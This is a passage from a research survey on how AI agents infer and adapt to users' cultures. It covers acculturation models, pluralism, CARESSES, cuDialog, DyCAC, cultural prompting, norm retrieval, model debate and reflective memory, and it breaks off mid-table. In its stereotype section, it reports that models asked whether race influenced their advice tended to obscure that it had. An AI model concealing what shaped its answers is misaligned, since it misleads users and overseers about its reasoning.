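People who work abroad also change their behaviour without necessarily changing their values. *Cross-Cultural Code-Switching* (Molinsky, 2007) defines code-switching as deliberately changing one's behaviour in a particular interaction to suit the norms of a foreign setting. The person has to behave in unfamiliar ways well enough for a local audience, and may have to cope with acting against their own values.

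His example is an Iranian businesswoman who shakes hands with Western men. If the custom is new to her and conflicts with her values, she faces both difficulties. If years in the West have made it familiar but she still thinks it wrong, she faces only the conflict. If it is familiar and she never shared the Iranian view of contact between men and women, she isn't switching at all, though the handshake looks the same in all three cases.

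An agent can fail in two similar ways. It may not know how to write a suitably deferential letter to a Korean grandfather, or it may know how but be unwilling to include the flattering falsehood that the letter seems to require. According to Molinsky, a person whose behaviour conflicts with their values may feel guilt or distress, which is a sign that they still hold those values. But an agent's replies offer no comparably reliable sign, so a researcher has to rely on tests like those above to find out whether it still holds its values.

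Longer contact between cultures raises the question of which culture the agent should adapt to. Psychologists call the resulting changes *acculturation*. John Berry's framework, which Sam and Berry (2010), in *Acculturation*, summarise, asks whether people want to maintain their heritage culture and whether they seek contact with the wider society. The answers give four strategies:

| | Seeks contact with the wider society | Has little contact with it |
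|---|---|---|
| Maintains heritage culture | Integration | Separation |
| Doesn't maintain it | Assimilation | Marginalization |

A study of more than 4,000 young immigrants in 13 countries found that integration was the most common strategy overall, but separation was the most common among those of Turkish origin, at 40.3%. Among those of Vietnamese origin, 33.1% favoured integration and 25.6% assimilation. People may also choose different strategies for work, family and religion, and discrimination can prevent them from choosing.

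Suppose the user takes the job. A year later she may want to deal with her manager as her new colleagues do, while still sending money home and asking her father's permission to marry. An agent couldn't infer this from her passport or address. Sam and Berry report that people who integrate are often better adjusted, but they caution that researchers can't establish cause and effect. Their finding would therefore be a poor reason for an agent to nudge every immigrant towards integration.

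The four strategies apply loosely to the agent itself. An agent that keeps its own values while working within the user's customs resembles someone who integrates, and one that adopts the community's judgments resembles someone who assimilates. However, the agent's "heritage" is a set of defaults from its training, and there is less reason to preserve those than a culture that people live by.

### Three kinds of pluralism

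Sorensen and colleagues approach the problem from the side of the developer, who wants one model to serve people who disagree. They distinguish three kinds of pluralism:

- Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of publicly acceptable ideas, means that a response covers every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The user would read the case for going, the case for staying and perhaps the case for taking her parents along.
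- Steerable pluralism means that, given a question and an attribute such as a culture or a school of thought, the model's response faithfully reflects that attribute. Steered towards her relatives' outlook, the agent would explain why she should stay.
- Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of people in her country would tell her to stay, the agent would say so in 70% of conversations.

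Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate an opinion poll. But if an agent used it to give advice, the answer a user got would depend on chance. In comparisons with the World Values Survey, a model scores better when the distribution of its answers is closer to that of the survey respondents.

Training a model as an assistant also tends to make its answers match people's survey answers less closely. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with Japanese and American survey answers using Jensen-Shannon distance, where 0 is a perfect match. For Google's Gemma 7B, this training raised the distance from Japan from 0.33 to 0.51 and the distance from the United States from 0.36 to 0.52. The two countries were 0.26 apart, so the trained model was about twice as far from each population as the populations were from each other.

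Overton pluralism is closest to reporting local views. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision produces false balance, where a fringe opinion gets the same space as a well-supported one.

Cultural adaptation is usually classed as steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural alignment and personalisation this way. But steerability doesn't separate expressing a view from adopting it, which is the distinction that matters most here. A reply that reflects the outlook of the user's relatives could be an impersonation the user asked for to rehearse a difficult conversation, or it could be the agent's own advice. The text might be nearly identical, but the agent has changed its own judgement only in the second case. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering by a broad attribute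 can reduce a group to a stereotype.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the question of whether success should be defined by the judgements of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. It identifies a promising gap in Overton pluralism for a particular group. For this user, that would mean describing the range of views reasonable people in her community hold, including those of cousins who left and parents who urged them to go. She would probably learn more from that than from a single "local view" or a survey of worldwide opinion.

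### Appropriateness instead of shared values

Leibo and colleagues are less interested in making one model represent everybody. They think societies hold together without agreement on values, because people share ways of preventing and settling conflicts. One of these is a sense of what is appropriate, which guides how people act, speak and dress. Among strangers, this sense rests on norms, which people enforce by approving or disapproving of what others do.

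What is appropriate depends on the situation, people's roles and identities, and culture. A man may joke about his own father's faults, but a listener who agrees too heartily breaks a norm. The same language model could power both a technical support app and a comedy-writing app, and a joke that suits the comedy app would be out of place in the support app.

Most of this amounts to a change of context in the value-weight model. Leibo and colleagues, however, explain human decisions without weights. In their account, people act by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. They may ask themselves what a person like them does in a situation like this. If agents also work this way, the weights are an observer's summary of their choices and play no part in producing them.

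The theory also challenges the line between manners and morals. Drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, Leibo and colleagues argue that people don't experience their morality as a universal core with local additions. Breaking a purely local rule can feel as serious as breaking one that every culture shares. For example, a developer might treat forms of address as a matter of style, while the user thinks it wrong to call an elder by a first name. This is a good reason to take errors of manner seriously. The five kinds of adaptation are still distinct, because they differ in what changed in the agent, however strongly the user feels about it.

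Behaviour that a community considers appropriate may also be wrong. Leibo and colleagues mention slavery, which whole societies once considered appropriate, and the unrewarding office tasks that fall mostly to women. An agent that fully understood what the user's community considers appropriate could predict what her relatives will say if she leaves, but it would still have to answer her question about what she should do.

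Leibo and colleagues attribute much of the blandness of chatbots to missing context. A chatbot usually doesn't know who is asking, or why, so it falls back on the tone of a corporate helpline. They would supply facts such as the user's region and role, the app's purpose and the dates of local holidays, which can improve replies without changing the model's weights. They would also let communities customise their own agents. An agent's verdicts could then differ between communities because the members had chosen them, and the agent would not have to guess from a user's background.

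### Whether a model has any values to adapt

A claim about how much weight an agent gives a value is a claim about its choices, so it doesn't depend on whether a language model has values or only produces text. Saying that an agent gives family duty more weight for some users means predicting what it will recommend to them when the circumstances are equal, and that prediction can turn out to be false.

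Huang and colleagues found that some of the values Claude expresses are much steadier across tasks than others. They measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of each value's frequency by its mean. The ratio was lowest for transparency (1.23) and helpfulness (1.30), which Claude expressed in all kinds of conversations. Other values depended heavily on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice. The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of cases when it supported the user's values, but in only 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is suitable responsiveness or sycophancy.

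A more serious objection is that an agent's values may be too easy to change to count as values, since we wouldn't credit a person with principles that changed on request. Leibo and colleagues observe that a model will often drop its values if asked, and that a one-line instruction can make it act like a righteous person or a psychopath.

Whether an agent has values that could adapt is a matter of degree. A researcher can test how it weighs family duty against a career under its normal instructions, and how much pressure it takes to shift that balance. An agent that answers consistently across many such dilemmas has stable priorities that could move towards a user's culture. If its answers fit no stable priorities even under fixed instructions, the researcher can describe how its replies vary between users but has no grounds for saying that its values adapted.

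## How an agent represents and infers the user's culture

To take a user's culture into account, an agent needs some description of it, the user's *cultural profile*. The profile might be a set of scores, a list of probable likes and dislikes, or an unstated assumption that shows only in the replies. A developer has to decide where the profile comes from and how easily the user's own words can override it. These choices differ across three systems built over about a decade.

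### CARESSES: a first guess that the user can replace

CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that began in 2017, developed conversational software for robots that keep older people company. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017) proposes treating a person's national culture as a hint about their cultural identity, while allowing for differences between individuals. According to *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021), the software stores its knowledge in three layers:

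- General concepts, such as tea and coffee, are the same for every user. They include concepts from all the cultures the system covers, so a user's background never rules out a topic.
- Culture-specific entries contain sentences that experts wrote for a particular culture, along with a "likeliness", which is the probability that someone from that culture would feel positively about the concept.
- Person-specific entries record what the robot has learned about this user.

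The user says which culture they identify with, and the robot starts from that culture's probabilities. It might bring up tea with an English user and coffee with an Italian. Suppose the English likeliness for tea is 0.8, but an English resident says she can't stand it. The software records a low value for her. *Sustainable Cloud Services for Verbal Interaction with Embodied Agents* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2022) describes a later version of the system in which this personal value overrides the cultural one. The figure for English people in general stays at 0.8.

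Letting one remark outweigh the group figure makes sense if most variation in values lies within countries, as Taras and colleagues found. But a remark about tea covers only one topic, and the later version has about 3,000. To avoid asking about all of them, the CARESSES researchers use a Bayesian network, which links related probabilities so that evidence about one changes the others. *Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (2022) describes a network that connects statements about a cultural group with statements about an individual who identifies with it. If an English resident says he enjoys sumo wrestling, the robot raises its estimate that he would enjoy other aspects of Japanese culture. The robot can then ask fewer questions, but it could also stereotype him because of a single hobby.

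The profile affects how the robot greets people, what it talks about and which activities it suggests, but the design does not give family duty more weight for one resident than for another.

### The care-home trial

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the software in nine care homes in England and Japan. Of the 33 residents who completed the trial, 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. Twelve used a robot with the full software, 11 used a robot with a limited version, and ten received only their usual care. Those with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks.

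*The CARESSES study protocol* specifies that the limited robot had the same functions as the full one. But it had no information about the resident's culture, drew on a smaller generic knowledge base, and didn't apply what it learned about one topic to related ones. For example, it might bow to an English resident and ask about Bollywood films. It still stored what residents told it, so comparing the two robots tests whether cultural knowledge adds anything to ordinary personalisation.

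Average emotional wellbeing, on a 100-point scale, rose from 83.0 to 89.3 with the full robot, barely changed with the limited one (74.2 to 74.9), and fell from 82.8 to 67.6 with usual care. The difference between the full robot and usual care was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but it was the only significant result among the 12 outcomes in that comparison. Most of the difference came from the decline among the ten residents without a robot, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that disappointment at not getting one may have lowered some residents' mood. Loneliness did not change significantly.

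The reported differences between the two robots were not statistically significant, with the lowest p-values at about 0.07. Residents also rated the two similarly for cultural competence, at 22.4 and 21.3 out of 28. A trial this small could easily miss a real effect. It offers some evidence that a robot's company helps, but doesn't establish that knowing a resident's culture helps more than remembering what the resident says.

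### cuDialog: learning culture from film subtitles

CARESSES depends on experts to write its sentences and on users to name their culture. Cao, Chen and Hershcovich (2024), in *Bridging Cultural Nuances in Dialogue Agents through Cultural Value Surveys*, tried to extract cultural information from dialogue itself. Their dataset, cuDialog, contains subtitles from films and television shows in five genres from 13 countries. The subtitles are all in English so that the language doesn't reveal the country. Each example contains five lines of conversation and the three lines that follow, and is labeled with the country and its six Hofstede scores, which cover traits such as individualism and power distance.

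Cao and colleagues first trained models to identify the country. The best F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 76.8 out of 100 for comedy to 88.5 for action. Random guessing among the 13 countries would be right about 8% of the time. They then trained models to predict the six Hofstede scores from the first five lines. The predictions of a multilingual model, mBART, had correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 with the true scores, while those of two English-only models had correlations between −0.11 and 0.08.

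These results show that the subtitles contain clues to a film's country, but not that a model can detect a speaker's values. Every German dialogue has the same six target scores, so a model can do well by recognising that the film is German. In one example from the paper, a character describes an execution and a listener asks sarcastically whether there will be more details. The target score for uncertainty avoidance is 65 because that is Germany's score, whatever the characters think about uncertainty.

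The clues could also be names, places or traces of translation. One model was especially good at recognising American, Australian and Canadian dialogue, which Cao and colleagues link to the dominance of English in its training. It may also be because most of those films were originally in English, while the other subtitles were a mixture of human and machine translation.

The last experiment used the predicted cultural scores to generate dialogue. The model's encoder converts the input text into lists of numbers called hidden states. Cao and colleagues attached the scores to these hidden states, and the decoder used both to write the reply. They compared the output with the film's actual next lines using BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

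| Genre | mBART | mBART with cultural scores | mT5 | mT5 with cultural scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 23.48 | 23.44 | 2.24 | 2.41 |
| Comedy | 2.60 | 8.90 | 2.27 | 2.68 |
| Drama | 2.43 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.53 |
| Romance | 14.91 | 14.13 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Crime | 12.11 | 12.95 | 2.14 | 2.36 |

BLEU rose in seven of the ten comparisons, usually by less than one point. The large exception was mBART on comedy, which rose from 2.60 to 8.90 with the cultural scores. But this gain may have little to do with culture, because mBART's baseline was erratic. Without the cultural scores, it reached 23.48 on action, even though it had less action to train on than comedy. Giving the model the wrong country's cultural scores would test this. If BLEU rose just as much, the cultural content of the scores couldn't be the reason.

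BLEU measures how much the wording of a model's continuation overlaps with the script. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a good continuation can score badly because it differs from the one in the film. BLEU also doesn't measure whether a reply is respectful or wise. If a character insults his grandmother, a model that produces the same insult gets the best score. Film characters are also talking to each other, so predicting their lines is a different skill from advising a German user.

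### DyCAC: a mixture of countries that changes with each message

cuDialog gives each dialogue one country. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, object to treating culture as a fixed label, because a person may draw on several cultures and behave differently as a conversation develops. Their system, DyCAC, adds a series of prompts to an existing language model without retraining it.

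After each message, the model extracts facts, signs of mood and features of the speaker's style. It then selects several countries that seem to fit and gives each one two ratings between 0 and 1. The *prior* is how plausible it is that the speaker comes from that country. The *compatibility* is how natural the dialogue would be for someone from there. DyCAC multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

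weightᵢ = (priorᵢ × compatibilityᵢ) / Σⱼ (priorⱼ × compatibilityⱼ).

It drops countries with very low weights, rescales the rest, and uses them to average the countries' Hofstede scores. Finally, it blends this average with the model's direct estimate of the speaker's style on the same six dimensions:

final profile = (1 − λ) × country average + λ × observed style,

where λ sets how much the observed style counts.

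If two countries have equal priors and compatibilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their weights are also 0.8 and 0.2. With power-distance scores of 35 and 80, their weighted average is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 80 = 44. If the speaker's own style suggests a score of 20 and λ is 0.3, the final score is 0.7 × 44 + 0.3 × 20 = 36.8.

This precision matters less because DyCAC's last step sorts each score into low (below 35), medium (35 to 65) or high (above 65) and looks up an instruction for that band. Both 44 and 36.8 are medium, so the agent gets the same instruction for either score, which is to be polite and respectful without being stiff. In this example, λ would have to exceed 0.375 for the score to be low and the agent to be told to speak plainly, as an equal.

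Most of the instructions concern manner, but those for individualism also cover how the agent frames choices. The agent should present choices in terms of personal benefit when the individualism score is high, and in terms of harmony and shared outcomes when it is low. If a woman is deciding whether to leave her parents for a job abroad, this framing could affect which considerations she thinks about, even if the agent's recommendation stayed the same.

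The weighting formula resembles Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence. Bayes' rule requires a prior set before the new evidence arrives, but DyCAC's prior and its compatibility rating both depend on the latest message, so the same message can count twice. If a message produced values of 0.8 and 0.2 for both the prior and the rating, the weights would be 0.64/0.68 and 0.04/0.68, or about 0.94 and 0.06, and the agent would become more confident without any additional evidence.

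The profile may not track culture. In an example from Dai and colleagues, someone facing a prisoner's dilemma begins by pointing out that one of the two could go free. DyCAC shifts the profile towards highly individualist countries such as the United States, then towards collectivism when the speaker turns to cooperation. But people anywhere might talk about their own interests and then agree to cooperate. In 70.4% of the test conversations, the country with the greatest weight changed more than twice. A person's upbringing doesn't change during a conversation, so the countries seem to be mainly labels for conversational styles.

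### How much of DyCAC's gain comes from culture

Dai and colleagues tested DyCAC on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played conversations between two characters with their own social goals. GPT-4o scored each conversation on seven measures, including believability, the effect on the relationship and whether the character achieved its goal. DyCAC raised the overall score from 3.56 to 3.80 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and from 3.67 to 3.82 for the larger Gemma4-26B. Asking Gemma to think step by step was enough to raise its score to 3.72, a third of the improvement with DyCAC.

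To see which parts of DyCAC mattered, they removed them from the Qwen version one at a time:

| Version | Overall score | Drop from full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full DyCAC | 3.80 | – |
| Without cultural profile | 3.61 | 0.19 |
| Without extraction of facts, mood and style | 3.64 | 0.16 |
| Without memory | 3.65 | 0.15 |
| Unmodified model | 3.56 | 0.24 |

The 0.24 gain can't be divided among the cultural profile, extraction and memory by removing each in turn, because the parts evidently depend on one another. Removing the cultural profile loses 0.19, or about four-fifths of the gain, while removing extraction loses two-thirds and removing memory loses more than half. Together, the three drops add up to 0.50, about twice the whole gain.

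Removing the cultural profile also removes its instructions, many of which are good advice in any country, such as offering a concrete next step or putting warmth before dominance. An agent given a fixed set of such instructions, or a randomly chosen country, would be a fairer comparison. SOTOPIA also doesn't measure whether a reply suits the other character's culture, and the Qwen version's largest gains were in achieving goals and obtaining information.

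A second benchmark, CEDAR, is more relevant to cultural adaptation because its questions are about which emotion a situation would evoke, and the right answer can differ between seven languages. On its text-only questions, Gemma3-12B scored 31.4% without DyCAC, 41.2% with DyCAC restricted to the single most heavily weighted country, and 41.9% with the full mixture. The mixture may help, but it accounted for only 7% to 34% of the total improvement across two models and two sets of questions.

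### Names, languages and shops as clues

DyCAC explicitly prompts the model to guess which countries the speaker might come from. An ordinary assistant may make a similar guess without being prompted to. One common clue is the user's name, which users include in CVs and emails and some assistants store. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave models 900 first names from 30 countries and asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. They measured how often an answer leaned towards one culture and subtracted the rate for prompts without a name.

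For Japanese, Korean and Indian names, the increase was often between 20 and 35 percentage points, but some Canadian, Swedish and Swiss names made suggestions from those countries less common. When a name was common to several cultures, the answers favoured some of those cultures over others. For "Maria", 11.5% of answers leaned towards Mexico, 9.0% towards Italy and 0.8% towards Portugal.

When models had to choose a single country for a name, they tended to favour the more dominant culture. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, they recognised Canada as a possibility but chose another country, most often the United States. They also frequently assigned Mexican names to Spain. The Canadian result may reflect sound reasoning, because far more people called James live in the United States than in Canada. But population can't explain the choice of Spain, which has far fewer people than Mexico. Even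 when the most likely country is a reasonable guess, an agent that always acts on it will be wrong about nearly every Canadian called James.

Other clues are more informative. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* describes conversations that mention a local shopping site or use a country's phone-number format. After one such clue, the best models identified the intended country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right. In a small follow-up with translated conversations, the language alone made the task nearly trivial. However, the study covered only ten countries, few of which share a main language. A message in Spanish or Arabic could come from many more countries.

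The models in that study were choosing units of measurement, which are standard within most countries. Someone who buys a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac probably wants the temperature in Celsius, whether she grew up in Lyon or Seoul, but her purchase is poor evidence of what she thinks she owes her parents. Location is likewise a good guide to prices, laws and local manners, but a weaker guide to the values of a migrant, a visitor or a member of a minority.

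Different clues to the same background can also produce different answers. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six kinds of clue across seven models on writing and advice tasks. The clues' effects were highly correlated overall but varied enough to change conclusions about bias. An agent that responds well when users state their background may therefore respond differently when it has only a name.

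### Stereotypes, and the trouble with ignoring identity

A correct guess about someone's background can still lead to worse advice. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) had models recommend universities and neighbourhoods to imaginary American users. Some users stated their race, some mentioned something associated with a racial group, some wrote in an associated dialect, and others gave no indication of race.

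Recommendations shifted most when users stated their race. They moved towards places where more people of that race lived or studied, though much less for White users. An incidental mention had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had a slight effect in some cases. The explanations changed as well. When only dialect differed, they put more emphasis on lenient admissions for Hispanic students and on part-time work opportunities for Black students. If the user then asked whether race had influenced the answer, the models tended to obscure that it had.

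One solution is to forbid such guesses. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a system that generates cultural guidance for another model, includes an instruction not to infer cultural identity from names or language. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't guarantee that the clues have no effect. The models that Kantharuban and colleagues tested responded to clues without being asked to.

Ignoring identity also disadvantages some users. When users gave no indication of race, the recommendations were closest to those for White users, so other users had to disclose more than White users did to get suggestions that suited them. The models are from 2024, but the same problem arises with any agent whose default fits some people better than others, because an agent that declines to guess a user's identity still applies its default.

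### Country averages and people with more than one culture

An agent that correctly identifies a user's country still learns only a limited amount about that user's values. If 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries, guessing from the country's average instead of the average for everyone reduces the typical error by only about 11% (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). DyCAC's country profiles have this limitation, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles miss subcultures.

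Averaging several countries' scores creates a further problem for migrants and people of mixed background. For example, a woman might defer to her father but speak to her manager as an equal. If an agent gives equal weight to a country that scores 80 for power distance and one that scores 35, it would assign her 57.5 and recommend moderate deference to both men. This is wrong in both cases because the average doesn't show that she has two sets of habits and knows when to use each.

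DyCAC can partly compensate, because a message about her father may shift the weights one way and a message about her manager the other, but it has to infer the shift from her wording. A profile with separate entries for situations such as family and work would represent her better. The person-specific layer in CARESSES comes closer to this, since it stores a separate value for each topic, though most of these topics are things to chat about.

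### Privacy

An inferred profile can contain things the user chose not to mention. DyCAC's prompts have the model record any name, age, job, location or relationship that comes up, infer desires the speaker hasn't stated, and keep revising a list of likely countries of origin. A refugee's country might be at the top of that list even if she has carefully avoided naming it. If the system stored the list, a leak could expose her. If the guess was wrong, she would have no reason to correct it.

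Grassi and colleagues reduce the risk by keeping the profile on the user's own device. The device sends the current topic and the user's recorded preferences to the server with each message, and the server returns updated versions without storing them. The user's name never leaves the device, which inserts it into a sentence just before the robot speaks. This protects people from a leak at the server, but not from someone with access to the device. It also doesn't address whether the system should have made the inference.

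### Asking the user

Asking avoids many of these problems, but it takes up the user's time and can feel intrusive. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. An agent should ask if

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking.

If a wrong guess about the user's culture is 20 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. A mistake about oven temperature units is easy to notice, and the agent can avoid guessing by giving both Celsius and Fahrenheit. But when a user wants advice about leaving their parents, even a fairly confident guess isn't good enough.

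The choice of question also matters, because "What is your culture?" yields a label, and the agent then has to rely on what it associates with that label. In the study by Kantharuban and colleagues, the neighbourhoods that one model recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities. The agent would do better to ask the woman with the job offer how her family would react and how much their reaction matters to her. Those questions work whatever her background, and the answers bear directly on her decision.

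People can't always answer an agent's questions, though. A newcomer preparing to meet her partner's grandparents may not know that a greeting custom exists, so asking which greeting she prefers won't help her. The agent needs to ask where the grandparents come from and tell her which customs are likely to apply.

An agent can also act on a guess and state it, for example by saying "I'm assuming you live in Canada." Pawar and colleagues argue that models should tell users what they have assumed. But a model's explanation of what influenced its answer may be unreliable, as the answers about race showed. An application can show the user exactly what a stored profile contains and let her change it, which it can't do with an assumption that exists only inside the model.

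## Adapting during a conversation: instructions, retrieved norms and memory

Once an agent has some idea of the user's culture, the developer has to make that idea affect its replies. The easiest way is to change the text the model reads and leave its weights alone. The developer can name a culture in the instructions, add written norms that suit the situation, or let the agent keep notes on earlier conversations. These changes take effect at once and are easy to undo.

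### Cultural prompting

Cultural prompting means telling a model in its instructions which country or culture to answer for. After placing five GPT models on the cultural map, Tao and colleagues asked them the same ten survey questions again, this time telling each model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country. They did this for 107 countries and territories. With GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the answers moved closer to the real population's for 71% to 81% of these places. The average distance on the map between GPT-4o's answers and a country's fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

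For the other countries, the instruction didn't help or made things worse. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94. Finland's low starting distance partly explains its increase. If prompted answers typically land about 1.57 from their target, a country that starts only 0.20 away is likely to end up further away. That doesn't explain the increase for Taiwan, which was already more than 1.57 away.

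Newer models respond similarly. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and prompted them to answer for six countries. Seven of the eight moved closer to the requested cultures, but the models did poorly on Japan and China, even though two of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for more effective prompts and tested them on countries left out of the search. The optimised prompts improved the average match but still failed for some countries.

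Cultural prompting also involves telling the model to impersonate an average citizen, but a Jordanian who wants advice about a job abroad hasn't asked for that. Tao and colleagues tested only survey answers, so their results don't show how the instruction affects longer writing.

### Naming a culture or writing in its language

A user who writes in Turkish gives the agent a cultural cue, which might make an explicit instruction to take a Turkish perspective unnecessary. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared the two cues in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They put 63 items from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey to ten models in 11 languages, each paired with one country or region. Native speakers checked the translations. According to the 2025 preprint, some prompts used the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human". Others asked for the perspective of a person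 from a particular culture, such as a Turkish person, in either the local language or English.

For each survey question or Hofstede dimension, the researchers checked whether a model's scores rose and fell across the countries in step with people's scores. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. The averages across the ten models were:

| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions | World Values Survey questions |
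|---|---|---|
| Local language, no culture named | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, culture named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, culture named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the prompt's language altered the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but mostly in ways unrelated to how the real populations differ. When a prompt already named the culture, writing it in the local language made the answers match that population less well, possibly because models learn much about other cultures from English text, which often gives an outsider's view. Some replies did reflect an outsider's idea of a culture. Asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro described organising bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama 3.1, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade".

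The models did best on questions on which countries differ sharply, such as the importance of religion and whether casual sex is justifiable. The correlation was negative for the question about the importance of politics, even with the best prompt.

A model can also get many of these differences right while its answers as a whole stay close to its default. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested this by comparing a model's full set of answers to 23 World Values Survey questions with each population's full set. When the prompt asked in English for an Indian perspective, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.67 with Germans'. For a Chinese perspective, the figures were 0.43 with Chinese respondents and 0.75 with Germans. Asking for an Egyptian perspective partly worked, with correlations of 0.48 with Egyptians and 0.39 with Germans. They conclude that prompting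 doesn't overcome a systematic bias towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may differ for newer models.

The language of a prompt can still affect the advice a model gives. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models received the same information about a friend's depression in English and in Chinese. In English, they rated the depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. A bilingual user who switches languages could therefore get different advice about the same friend, even if they didn't want the agent to change its view of therapy. Naming a culture in the prompt had different effects on different models.

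### Supplying the norm

When a prompt names only a country, the model has to recall the relevant custom itself. A developer can instead use retrieval, which means searching a collection of written norms and adding the best matches to the prompt. One version of *NORMCRAFT* retrieves three norms this way. A search for similar text can easily return a rule about gifts in the wrong country, or a rule for weddings when the user is going to a funeral. The prompt therefore includes a warning that the norms may describe another group or situation, and an instruction to use them only where they apply. The model still has to decide whether a norm is relevant, which is the hard part.

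Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, provide an estimate of how much retrieval could help if it always found the right norm. They tested seven small open models on NormAd, the set of everyday scenes from 75 countries. Average accuracy rose from about 49% without the relevant rule to 67% with it. The rule also narrowed the gap between cultures, raising accuracy on scenes from African and Islamic countries from 82% to 94% of the accuracy on scenes from English-speaking countries. A real search would probably help less, because the benchmark always supplies the correct rule.

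### Debate between models

Ki and colleagues then had models check each other's judgements. Two models each read the scene and the rule and decide whether the behaviour is acceptable. They comment on each other's decisions, then decide again. If they still disagree, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, reads the debate and makes the final decision.

Across 21 pairs of models, debate averaged 76.3% accuracy, compared with about 67% for a single small model and 69% for one that reviewed its own answer. Debate helped most with neutral scenes, where the rule doesn't apply to what the character does. Supplying the rule had already made accuracy more even across cultures, and debate added slightly to that improvement.

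However, the larger model scored 79.2% when it judged the scenes on its own. Only a few pairs matched it, so a developer who can run the larger model as a referee would usually do better to ask it directly. The debate still has some value, because the small models' own answers generally improved before the referee was used.

A debate of this kind also does not bring local people's views into the conversation, because the debaters are general-purpose models with different training, and neither represents a culture. They debate whether an act fits a rule, so if the rule is out of date or describes only part of a society, they can agree on the wrong answer.

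### Learning norms that nobody states

People who move abroad often learn customs without anyone explaining them. They notice that a meeting went badly, guess why, and behave differently next time. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested whether a model can do the same.

The study uses 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. Each is based on one or more norms from existing collections, and Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote the details. The model under test, the *learner*, has a goal that it can reach only by following those norms. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, plays the other person.

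In one scenario, the learner manages an orchard in New Zealand and wants a long-term freight contract from Stacey Wilson, a logistics director who chats in a relaxed, joking way. The hidden norms are to be direct about expectations despite the casual tone, to appeal to common sense, and not to reopen agreed terms. If the learner mistakes her friendliness for a lack of seriousness and stays vague about costs, she turns the proposal down. She can become cold or change the subject, but her instructions forbid her to explain what the learner did wrong.

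The most successful version of the learner goes through the following steps:

1. It reads the setting, its goal, its relationship to the other person and any lessons from earlier sessions.
2. The two models talk for up to four rounds.
3. A judge compares the conversation with the hidden norms and gives a reputation score: 1 if the learner followed all of them, 0 if it left something out, and −1 if it broke any social expectation.
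4. The learner rereads the conversation and the change in its reputation, then writes down general rules that might explain the result.
5. The system stores the rules with a description of the setting. Before the next session, it retrieves the rules from the two most similar settings, one of which is always the same scenario.

The learner's weights never change. Everything it learns is in written notes, which a person could read, correct or delete.

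### Updating after each turn or after each session

Liu and colleagues compared this method, which they call reflective memory, with two others. In the first, the learner writes a sentence of reasoning about its goal and the likely norms before each reply, but keeps no lasting notes. In the second, adapted from part of DyCAC, the learner revises its notes on the other person's beliefs, desires and intentions at every turn.

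Six small open models each played 50 scenarios per country three times. The table gives their average reputation scores. For the two methods with memory, the average covers only the second and third attempts, when the learner had notes from an earlier attempt.

| Learner | No method | Reasoning each turn | Memory updated each turn | Memory updated each session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
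| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
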